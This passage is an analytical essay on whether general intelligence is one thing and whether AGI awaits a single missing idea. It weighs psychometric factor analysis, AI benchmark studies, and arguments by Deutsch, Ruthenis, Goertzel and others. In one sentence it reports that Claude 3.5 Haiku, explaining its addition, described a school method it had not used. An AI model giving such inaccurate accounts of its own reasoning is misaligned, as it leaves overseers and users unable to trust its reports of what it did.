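The missing-idea view is most plausible if general intelligence is a single thing, because then there is a single thing to discover. But people use the term in at least three ways. Psychologists usually mean a common factor, a statistical quantity that summarises how scores on different tests rise and fall together. Some computer scientists mean how well a system does across many goals and environments, or how efficiently it learns to do well in them. Others mean a particular mechanism that people have and today's machines may lack. Evidence for general intelligence in one sense is not necessarily evidence for it in the others.

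### Spearman's common factor

The common factor goes back to experiments that the British psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. He tested the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire on how well they could tell apart musical notes, shades of grey and weights, and compared the results with gradings of their intelligence. The average correlation between the two was 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Spearman thought that errors of measurement were hiding a closer connection. The sense tests correlated with one another by only 0.25 on average and the intelligence gradings by 0.55, so he corrected the figure:

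0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1

He inferred that the factor common to the sense tests was also the factor common to the intelligence gradings. More generally, he attributed the correlations between dissimilar abilities to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists now call the common factor g, and have mostly forgotten that he allowed for a group of functions.

Factor analysis, the method that grew out of this work, starts from a simple model of each test:

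score = a × g + a part specific to that test

The number a is the test's loading, which measures how strongly the score depends on g. If all the scores are on the same scale and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would have these correlations:

| | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|
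| Test A | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test B | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test C | | | 0.42 |

A researcher has only the correlations and works backwards to the loadings. One factor is enough here because the rows of correlations are in proportion. A's correlations with C and D are both 1.125 times B's. Real scores never fit perfectly, so the researcher adds factors until the remaining correlations look like chance. The average of the squared loadings is the share of the variation in scores that g accounts for, here 57.5 per cent. For human intelligence tests the share is typically 40 to 60 per cent, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Most psychologists think g is a cause of people's performance, but the calculation would give the same result if g were only a summary of that performance.

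### Thomson's dice

Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that the same pattern can appear when there is no general factor at all. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to keep psychology out of the argument. Each die stood for a small ability, and a score on a test was the total of a particular set of dice. Two tests that share some dice have a correlation of

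dice shared / √(dice in one test × dice in the other)

Thomson designed ten tests that used 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several. He and his students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. Spearman's check for a general factor should give a result near 1 when such a factor exists. Thomson's dice gave 1.04, even though no die counted towards more than five of the ten tests.

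He had arranged the overlaps by hand, but he later developed a version in which they arise by chance. Suppose a mind has 10,000 small abilities, all independent and equally important, and tests A, B, C and D draw at random on 8,100, 6,400, 4,900 and 3,600 of them. A uses 81 per cent of all the abilities, so it should share about 81 per cent of B's 6,400, or 5,184. The correlation between A and B is then

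5,184 / √(8,100 × 6,400) = 5,184 / 7,200 = 0.72

The same calculation for the other five pairs reproduces the whole table above, so nobody could tell from the scores whether one ability or 10,000 produced them. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and also finds the two statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain.

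Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, since he had shown only that the correlations could not settle whether it exists. Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman by pointing out that small abilities which can each help with any test are already general, so Thomson had only divided g into pieces. An engineer would only need to invent one piece and make 10,000 copies if the pieces are alike, but if they are 10,000 different skills, somebody has to supply every one. Tredoux also notes that hard problems require steps in the right order, so something must coordinate the pieces, and Thomson's model leaves this out.

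### The common factor in AI scores

AI researchers can run the same analysis on models instead of pupils, using benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) instead of school tests. They usually find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analysed scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026 for 96 model versions on twelve benchmarks, and found that every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. Four of the twelve imitate paid work or tasks with tools. A model's average score on the other benchmarks predicted its score on one of these four, accounting for 77 per cent of the variation. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81 per cent, but the average did better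 under some of the prediction methods Zhu tried.

These figures are a misleading basis for concluding that AI models are even more unified than people, because they mix early models with late ones. Among children aged from five to fifteen, reading correlates with running speed because older children are better at both. Similarly, late language models are better than early ones at nearly everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), removing the trend over time cut the main component's share of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks from 90 to 77 per cent. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release dates cut the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used a different leaderboard and concluded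 that its dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and cautions that a wide range of release dates pushes such figures up.

The number of factors also depends on what the tests cover. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models and settled on a general factor plus a separate one for each benchmark. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) needed three factors for 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, and how strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to how truthful it was. The method therefore does not automatically produce one dominant factor. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 freely downloadable models 13 tasks from human psychology and found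 two shared dimensions, the first of which was closely tied to model size. They also grouped the tasks into psychologists' categories, such as working memory and social reasoning. These groups did not predict a model's scores reliably better than random groups did, so the categories psychologists use for people may not suit language models.

In 2025 Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* described two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at all of them because customers want that and developers pay for it. Thomson raised the same problem using dice, but here companies' spending could produce the pattern instead of chance.

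Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a weak second dimension. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at long tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding. Levent Alpöge has since used Claude to find his computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the weakness in mathematics was not permanent. But the proof does not show whether Claude improved through special training in mathematics or as a result of progress elsewhere.

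### Many goals and one number

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on any particular set of tests. In 2007 they proposed to measure an agent, meaning anything that acts, by its success in every environment a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

Here Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π. An environment μ, such as a maze or a game, responds to each action with something to observe and a reward. E is the set of all such environments that a program could run, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. An agent scores highly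 by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. More important for the dispute over AGI, Υ doesn't depend on how an agent earns its rewards, so an agent with one excellent learning method and an agent with thousands of separate programs could get the same score.

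François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in 2019 that a high score on known tasks shows skill rather than intelligence, since a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after twenty games and the other after twenty million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. In Epoch AI's contingent world, a model could score very well on every benchmark and still do badly on Chollet's measure.

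The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) also think of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they deny that any single number can capture it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they argue that every way of weighting the goals is arbitrary. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in working out what people want, while another scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the second system wins by 65 to 60. If mathematics counts double, the first wins by 70 to 63. Human ability isn't a neutral standard either, because people are good at what their history prepared them for. They learn to speak easily but find abstract logic difficult, and they cannot sense electric fields in water.

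Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with mistakes that few people would make. The models that Hou and colleagues tested fit this description. One task was to name a colour while ignoring a word that might name a different one. A conflicting word lowered people's accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent and the models' from 93 to 56 per cent. If intelligence can be this uneven, we can't tell whether a system has general intelligence from a silly mistake or a high score on an IQ test.

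The choice of weights matters less when one system is better than another at nearly everything, because any sensible weighting then ranks them in the same order. New models are often better in this way than those of a few years earlier. However, the benchmarks used in such comparisons mostly cover tasks that people already care about, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that these are a tiny part of what a mind might do.

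### A mechanism that a system has or lacks

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, holds almost the opposite view. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that "the general-intelligence property is binary", meaning that a system either has it or does not. David Deutsch also thinks AGI differs in kind from other programs.

Ruthenis's main analogy for general intelligence is Turing-completeness. A set of rules is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A basic pocket calculator is not Turing-complete, because it cannot store a program and choose its next step based on the last result. A few simple additions would make it so. Further additions might make it faster or easier to use, but would not extend what it can compute. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence might have a similar threshold.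 People can form a concept of almost anything, with pen and paper if necessary, and then reason with the concept instead of its parts, as when a chess player thinks of a long series of moves as one strategy. Ruthenis argues that any agent would need this ability, because the world is far too big to fit in its head and it can't know in advance which concepts it will need.

On this account, language models only look general. If somebody tells a model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2. The model uses the new information, but only by putting it into a slot that training had already prepared. Ruthenis suggests that models do everything this way, drawing on an enormous tree of ready-made modules without being able to build new ones.

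The comparison with Turing-completeness shows that a sharp threshold is possible, which is partly why Ruthenis offers it, but it is weak evidence that intelligence has one. Computers have been Turing-complete, apart from their limited memory, since the 1940s, and for decades nobody could get them to hold a conversation. A universal machine can run any program, but somebody or something still has to find the right one, and finding it seems to be most of what intelligence is for.

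The theory is also hard to test, because Ruthenis allows that the general mechanism might at first be weak and seldom used. A system could have it and still behave mostly like one without it, so a failure would not prove that the mechanism was missing, and a success might come from an unusually rich stock of modules. But Ruthenis also claims that systems without the mechanism will be useless for intellectual progress. Given the mathematics that language models did in late 2026, either the best of them already have the mechanism, or a system can do important research without it. If they have it, no single discovery of this kind is still missing, and if they do not, the mechanism matters less than Ruthenis expected.

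### Accumulated content and the method that gathers it

Robin Hanson, whose account of babbling came up earlier, thinks that broad ability is mostly accumulated content. On this view, a mind becomes general by collecting a huge number of particular facts, tools and habits, each useful in a limited area. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page that maps the dispute, illustrates it with two analogies. Intelligence could be more like a car, a single product that a firm can specialise in making, or more like a city, which contains so many different things that nobody can specialise in making it. Hanson's view is close to the city analogy. In a comment quoted on the page, he disagrees that a few simple general tools would be enough for most of the world's work, but concedes that neither side can easily prove the other wrong.

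The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and much of it does not concern the brain, so evolution must have specified the brain's starting design in considerably less. GPT-3's parameters take up more than 450 times as much space as the whole genome. If an adult's knowledge is even roughly as large, nearly all of it must come from experience, as Hanson's view implies. But the genome's size also suggests that the machinery for acquiring that knowledge can be fairly compact. The size doesn't settle how many ideas that machinery contains, because 750 megabytes can hold the text of several hundred long books, which leaves room for thousands of separate mechanisms.

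Language models show how one method can produce many abilities. Engineers trained networks to predict text, and the networks learned to translate, do arithmetic and write verse without a separate program for each, using different internal mechanisms. So even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that intelligence has countless dimensions, and Hanson is right that it consists mostly of content, AGI could still depend on finding a single better way of learning.

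A common factor also does not imply that one idea is missing. People who run fast also tend to jump far and swim well, and an analysis of their results would yield a factor for general fitness. But fitness depends on the heart, lungs, muscles and much else, so no single part would make a mechanical athlete fit. Factor analysis also detects only what varies among the systems tested. If every healthy person had Ruthenis's mechanism to the same degree, it would contribute nothing to g, even if general intelligence depended on it. Likewise, if every current model lacked the same crucial ability, no analysis of their scores would reveal the gap.

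Experiments on transfer would be more informative. If training a model in one skill also improves its performance in distant ones, its learning method is already fairly general. If each skill has to be trained separately, developers may still need to work through a long list of skills, or to find a better method that makes the list unnecessary. Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark for something very unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the companies have trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

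## The argument that one idea is missing

David Deutsch thinks that general intelligence is a single capacity, and that we may be very close to knowing how to program it without being able to tell. He made the case in 2012 in an essay for the online magazine Aeon, of which the Oxford Martin School (2012) reproduces an abridged version. In his view the field had "made no progress whatever" in sixty years, and nobody could program an AGI any better than Turing could have. Put into steps, his argument is this:

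1. Computation is universal. With enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can imitate in any detail whatever the laws of physics require a physical object to do.
2. The brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever a thinking brain does, and AGI is possible.
3. People are generally intelligent because they can create new explanations. This ability differs in kind from what any other program does.
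4. Humans have the ability and apes do not.
5. The information needed for it must therefore lie in the differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, which are relatively few.
6. The missing knowledge is therefore small, and it is plausible that "just a single idea" stands in the way.

Deutsch added that the idea would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". A small amount of information can still be very hard to find. A safe's six-digit code is only 20 bits, but a thief who gets no hint when some digits are right may need a million attempts.

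### Why Deutsch looks to philosophy

Deutsch uses "explanation" to mean an account of why things happen, which can go beyond any pattern in what has happened so far. A LessWrong discussion, *link david deutsch on why we dont have agi yet*, quotes his example from the full essay. He had seen thousands of dates, all in years beginning with 19, yet was not surprised when years began with 20. Commenters replied that nobody learns about dates in isolation, and that someone who has watched other numbers roll over from 99 to 100 can predict the change from experience. That seems right about calendars, but a system can predict events without explaining them, like the network that learned to predict the paths of planets without learning the law of gravity.

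Deutsch takes his view of how explanations arise from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess at an answer, criticise the guess and try again. The data do not determine the guess. Deutsch thinks programmers cannot build this ability until somebody can describe it, and that describing it is a job for philosophy rather than computer science or neuroscience. He compared attempts to turn experience, rewards and punishments into ideas with attempts to cure infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours.

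Ben Goertzel answered that an artist can paint beautifully without a theory of beauty. Evolution is a better example, since it produced human brains without any theory. But a painter can see whether the picture is improving. Goertzel's reply works only if AI developers can also recognise progress, and Deutsch doubts that they can.

Deutsch's doubt comes from the way people normally specify a program. Suppose you want one that can explain dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. If you list the acceptable explanations in advance, you have already done the work yourself. Nor can a program administer the Turing test automatically, because the judge needs the ability being tested. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) went further and argued that an AGI has no fixed criterion of success. It could learn chess, but it could also refuse to play, or abandon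 a winning position for a more interesting one. Deutsch concluded that setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped". He also saw no reason to think that a program that fools a judge for longer is closer to being a person.

The weak point in Deutsch's argument is that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to put on a list of acceptable outputs, but Lean could check the one that Alpöge and Claude produced. Developers train language models on problems with checkable answers, a technique Deutsch wanted to drop, and this has helped produce new knowledge in mathematics. The procedure resembles Popper's, since the model guesses and the checker eliminates errors. Deutsch's objection is much stronger for problems where nobody knows how to write a checker.

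### How well the premises hold

Few people on either side of the dispute reject the first two premises. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) points out that Deutsch hardly needs universality here, because if a brain can think, it is natural to suppose that some machine could. Universality adds that the machine could be an ordinary computer. But it allows unlimited time and memory, and with those Block's table of stored replies would also work. The premises show that AGI is possible in principle, but not that it would run at a useful speed on any computer we could build.

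The argument for a single missing idea depends mostly on the third premise, that explaining differs in kind, and not just in degree, from everything else that programs do. If that is true, better chess engines and chatbots bring AGI no closer, and sixty years of work on them can count as no progress. Deutsch's own account of prehistory makes the premise difficult to test, because it implies that a creature could have general intelligence and show very little sign of it. He thinks our ancestors could create explanations before modern humans appeared, but used that ability for hundreds of thousands of years to copy their elders faithfully, with hardly any innovation.

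Deutsch bases his account of the difference between humans and apes on Richard Byrne's research into how gorillas learn from one another. He takes it to show that apes pick up useful behaviour without understanding its purpose, whereas a human learning to make fire has to guess why someone is cutting a groove in a piece of wood. He argues that nobody could imitate complex new behaviour without such guesses.

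Human children are less discerning than this suggests. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent and the steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, while the children tended to copy them. Copying without understanding may help human culture work, because a learner can pass on a good method even if nobody knows its purpose. The children may still have had explanations for what they did, but faithful imitation is poor evidence of them.

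### How much DNA separates us from chimpanzees

The fifth premise can be checked with numbers. *MUMmer4*, which describes a program for comparing genomes, matched 2.782 billion letters of human DNA with their counterparts in the chimpanzee and found them 98.07 per cent identical. The remaining 1.93 per cent comes to about 54 million letters. DNA has four letters, so each takes two bits:

54 million × 2 bits ≈ 107 million bits ≈ 13 megabytes

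This counts only the new letters. To turn one genome into the other, you would also need to know where each letter goes, which raises the figure to about 58 megabytes if the differences are scattered at random.

Both figures leave out the stretches that do not line up. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* reports that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome fails to align or has no simple one-to-one match, partly because of the limits of the method. It also reports an average of 327 million letters in structurally different regions for each ape lineage, or another 82 megabytes.

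The table converts these sizes into computer code, at 40 characters to a line and one byte to a character.

| What the estimate counts | Megabytes | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Differing letters in matched DNA | 13 | 340,000 |
| The same letters with their positions | 58 | 1.5 million |
| Structurally different regions | 82 | 2 million |

A minimal program that defines and trains a language model with GPT-2's design takes about 600 lines. Even the smallest estimate is more than 500 times that length.

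The part of the difference that matters for intelligence must be far smaller. Many of the structurally different regions are highly repetitive, and many of the other changes have no known effect on the brain. About half of the single-letter changes presumably happened in the chimpanzee lineage after it split from ours. Some differences between one human genome and one chimpanzee genome also vary among people, which is why *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions* compares eight human sequences with twelve from other apes. A change that many healthy people lack cannot be essential to general intelligence. But even if only 1 per cent of the smallest estimate mattered, that would still be about 3,400 lines, enough for several separate ideas.

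Deutsch is right that the difference is small compared with the whole genome of about 750 megabytes, but it isn't small enough to show that it contains only one idea. It could also contain no new idea. A programmer can change how many times a loop runs by editing a single character, and evolution may have enlarged the brain by similarly small adjustments to its growth.

### What apes already have

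The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is a list of changes to an ape, so it is useful only to someone who already has an ape to change. One commenter in *link david deutsch on why we dont have agi yet* imagines that intelligence needs A, B, C and D, and that chimpanzees have the first three. Humans would then differ from chimpanzees only by D, but D alone would not make anything intelligent. When Deutsch wrote, nobody knew how to build a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities, such as recognising individuals or climbing through a tree, so the remaining work might have been enormous even if the last step was small.

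Deutsch has a better answer to this now than he had in 2012. Machines can recognise faces and objects and understand speech, though they are still clumsy in unfamiliar physical surroundings. An ape may also need some of its abilities to survive but not to think, and an AGI could do without those. But he can't assume that the human addition would work on top of a language model, which differs from an ape's brain in almost every respect.

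A second group of objections concerns what evolution was selecting for. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, discusses an argument it calls "hominid variation" in its review *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. According to this argument, humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in certain ways, though little evolutionary time separates them, so perhaps AI will make a similar leap near the human level. AI Impacts replies that evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, and that early humans may not have been so far ahead of their relatives by that measure. If evolution had been selecting for skill in science and technology all along, it might have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were somewhat worse at both than we are.

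Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made much the same argument in 2018. He thought chimpanzees are bad at technology largely because evolution had hardly selected their ancestors for it, and that our own ancestors improved quickly once evolution started selecting for it. But AI companies work on useful abilities from the beginning, so he expected AI to pass through many intermediate stages. Deutsch partly agrees about evolution, since he thinks it selected for preserving culture and produced innovation as a by-product. He and Christiano disagree about whether the ability behind innovation could exist in a weaker form.

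A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so scale might explain much of the gap in intelligence without any new principle. Language models offer some support for this. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 and nearly the same design, yet it could do many things that GPT-2 could not. AI Impacts is wary of the claim that extra hardware will therefore produce a sudden jump. If adding hardware helped so much, developers would presumably have added a great deal of it before reaching the human level.

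Culture is the other rival explanation. AI Impacts notes that humans may owe their success less to superior individual minds than to groups that share innovations through language. Chimpanzees invent things, such as spears for hunting small primates, but their inventions don't accumulate as ours do. A person who grew up without other people would not invent algebra either. Deutsch can reply that something must explain why humans accumulate culture and apes don't, and that it could be the ability he says is missing. But better memory, more patience with children or a stronger urge to copy could also explain it, and none of those would be an idea that AI researchers need.

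AI Impacts also considers whether intelligence might come down to one algorithm. One reason it lists is that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly. Another is that the mental moves needed to play the board game Go might be nearly all that many other intellectual tasks require. If nobody has found the algorithm yet, finding it could cause a sudden advance. But if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is already the algorithm, the remaining work is mostly adjustment and adding hardware. AI Impacts finds the case for a sudden advance weak, because people have invented many simple things before and large jumps in technology are rare. It says it would change its mind given strong reason to think that intelligence is simpler than other inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

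### What a future model would have to do

Deutsch has agreed that one achievement would convince him he is wrong about language models. In September 2025 he joined Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, live from Oxford during Altman's talk at the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin, according to Telecom Live's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced if a future GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, a theory to reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics, and could tell the story of how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that he would.

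Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* objects that a model could solve quantum gravity and still be poor at other subjects. This matters if AGI means the full range of human mental work, but it matters less to Deutsch, who is looking for one ability that he thinks is all or nothing. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he wants the story as well as the solution because he thinks human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". He says we know from other people's histories that they are general intelligences.

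A model can easily make up a story about how it reached an answer, though. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in school, which it had not used. Anyone applying Deutsch's standard would have to compare the model's account with a record of what it had tried and rejected.

Fourteen months later, the physicist Chandrasekaran (2026) did publish a theory of quantum gravity produced with a language model. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* proposes a quantum version of general relativity for a universe without matter. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and on OpenAI's reasoning team, used about 400 million tokens of GPT-6 Astra for the work. A central claim of the paper is that a bounded region of spacetime has only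 finitely many independent quantum states. To show this, the paper puts a limit on a kind of clock that measures how far light travels along the region's edge, then argues that some states stay within the limit and that their number is finite.

Neither step is secure. *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (Mogni, 2026) examines a simplified version of the theory and finds that the lowest possible clock reading rises without limit as finer detail is included, so eventually no state qualifies. It is not known whether the full theory has the same problem. The argument that the number of states is finite also needs independent support, because it relies on a quantity that is finite only if the number of states is. The physicist Oppenheim makes a similar criticism of this circularity in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He also had a group of Claude agents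 list 21 known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the original paper against them. They judged that it solved one minor obstacle, sidestepped seven, dealt with six by assumption and did not mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check all of their work, but he knows the field well and thinks the paper is nowhere near a theory of quantum gravity.

He adds that physics has nothing like Lean, so false alarms will continue. Deutsch's objection to testable objectives is strongest here, because a developer can reward a model for a valid proof, but nobody can yet write a program that recognises a good new explanation of gravity.

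The mathematical proofs of November and December 2026 are better evidence against Deutsch, because they are correct. They show that a system trained with rewards can produce important new knowledge, which counts against his comparison to the bodily humours. They do not meet the standard he and Altman agreed on, because the Riemann hypothesis was already 167 years old and Alpöge decided to work on it with Claude. VentureBeat observes that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies.

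Deutsch could also say that a proof is not yet an explanation. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that 17 million lines of code do not. But mathematicians are already turning that code into something readable, and Claude's five-page answer to the invariant subspace problem is short enough to study now. A proof can also explain a great deal before anyone understands it.

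Deutsch's remaining demand is that a model choose a worthwhile problem for reasons of its own. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a colleague with a stricter standard, who denied that AI is creative because it has never posed a question as great as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström regards this as moving the goalposts, and almost no mathematician would be creative by that standard. Current models can suggest research problems when asked. It is much harder to establish that a model's reason for choosing a problem is its own and does not simply come from its training or instructions, and Deutsch has not said how he would tell.

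### Narrower claims about what is missing

Several AI researchers think that something important is missing without accepting Deutsch's philosophy. The closest to Deutsch is Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies the brain for clues about future AI. In 2025 he argued that AGI will probably come from an undiscovered learning algorithm similar to the one in the human cortex. His main evidence is that the same kind of brain that our ancestors used to hunt and gather later allowed people to build rockets, with no earlier civilisation to copy from. Language models, by contrast, start with a vast record of what people have already worked out. Byrnes expects that once researchers find the algorithm, building systems far beyond human ability will take relatively little further work.

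Unlike Deutsch, he is looking for something that neuroscience or machine learning could find. If a language model founded new fields over a period of years, with no new method of learning, that would be strong evidence against his view. The proofs of 2026 are a step in that direction, though they answered questions within established fields.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, emphasises that models generalise poorly. In a November 2025 interview he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, while the other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and has the better career. He said current models resemble the first student with even more practice. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, and Sutskever thinks AI still lacks some principle of learning that makes this possible. He described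 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies mainly made models larger, and said research was now becoming decisive again. He would be wrong if larger versions of existing models came to learn unfamiliar jobs from as little practice as people need, but high scores on tasks the models have practised would not settle the question.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the missing idea is a world model, a part of the system that predicts the results of its actions. He thinks that training on text cannot supply a good one, and that a house cat understands the physical world better than a language model does. In his design, a network learns from video and other sensory data by predicting a simplified description of the scene, because details such as how each leaf on a tree will move are unpredictable.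 LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops such systems. It would be strong evidence against his view if a model trained mainly on text could control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen after no more practice than a person would need.

But his version involves more than one idea. The design he published in 2022 has six modules, including perception, short-term memory and a part that evaluates outcomes, and they all have to work together. He also dislikes the term "general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised.

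Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the most cautious claim of the four. In January 2026 he said AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. His candidates included continual learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He has also allowed that scaling existing methods might be enough. His position is hard to refute, since he would be clearly wrong only if developers made several such breakthroughs and still had no AGI.

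Hassabis has also suggested a test that resembles the one Altman put to Deutsch. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The examiners would know the right answer, which they do not for quantum gravity. But the developers would have to keep every later idea out of the training data, and people would still be choosing the problem for the model.

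### Continual learning

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience after training has ended, and to retain what is learned. A new employee, for example, makes far fewer mistakes after six months than in the first week. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it retains what it learns during a task only as long as the text remains in its input.

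Continuing to train the model while it is in use is the obvious remedy, but this can damage what it has already learned. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two. It soon lost most of its ability to add one. The same parameters store both sets of facts, so adjusting them for the second set disrupts the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They can reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones or by protecting the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks, but training a model that serves millions of users also requires selecting which interactions are worth learning from.

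Developers mostly work around the problem. A model can write notes to itself and search them later, and the company can train a new version every few months. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's name or the reason an earlier attempt failed, but less well for skills, just as written instructions are a poor way to learn the violin. If better notes and more frequent training prove to be enough, continual learning will have needed only engineering, as people who think the parts already exist would expect. If models still cannot build up skill in an unfamiliar job over months, the case for a missing method is stronger.

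Deutsch's genetic argument doesn't help estimate how large that method would be. Chimpanzees learn throughout their lives, and they can tell roughly what will happen if they put their weight on a thin branch. If language models lack continual learning or a good model of the physical world, they lack something that humans share with chimpanzees, which a comparison of the two species' DNA leaves out.

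## The argument that the parts exist and need joining

In October 2012, a few days after Deutsch's essay appeared, Ben Goertzel answered it with *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He gave three reasons: computers were still weak compared with the brain, hardly anyone funded AGI research, and researchers faced an "integration bottleneck". In his view, intelligence depends on patterns that arise across a whole mind, and no single known algorithm produces them. The right combination of known algorithms might, but nobody had put one together. Evolution solved this problem for the brain by adapting its parts to one another over millions of years, as it did with the organs of the body.

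Two of these obstacles have since shrunk. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, much of it on computers far more powerful than any Goertzel could use in 2012. If he was right, the main remaining difficulty should be joining the parts.

### Cognitive synergy and OpenCog

Goertzel calls the right kind of combination "cognitive synergy", in which components share information so that when one gets stuck, another can help. For example, if a program reasons by chaining facts together and 100 facts might be relevant at each of five steps, it has 100^5, or ten billion, chains to consider. A second component that tracks which facts have been useful lately could cut the choice to five per step, leaving 5^5, or 3,125, chains. When a chain works, the reasoner sends the second component a list of the facts it used, so that component better predicts which facts will be useful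 next time. In an ordinary pipeline, each program passes its result to the next and gets no feedback.

OpenCog, an open-source project that began in 2008, was Goertzel's attempt to build a mind this way. Its programs shared one store of knowledge, a network of items, each with numbers for its certainty and importance. One program reasoned with probabilities, another directed attention, and a third evolved small programs by trial and error. Suppose a robot is learning to pick up an unfamiliar cup. The trial-and-error program generates dozens of grips. The reasoner uses the stored fact that cups break to reject grips that squeeze hard, before the robot has broken anything. Once a grip works, the reasoner can infer that it may also work for jugs and bowls.

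Researchers used OpenCog to control virtual characters, to analyse genetic data and for some of the work on the humanoid robot Sophia. OpenCog never came close to AGI. Around 2020 Goertzel's team began to rebuild it as OpenCog Hyperon, which can include language models among its components. The failure of a small project is weak evidence against his view, because he had named poor funding and slow computers as obstacles in advance. But his central idea remains undemonstrated at anything near the scale of a whole mind.

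### An inventory of ten abilities

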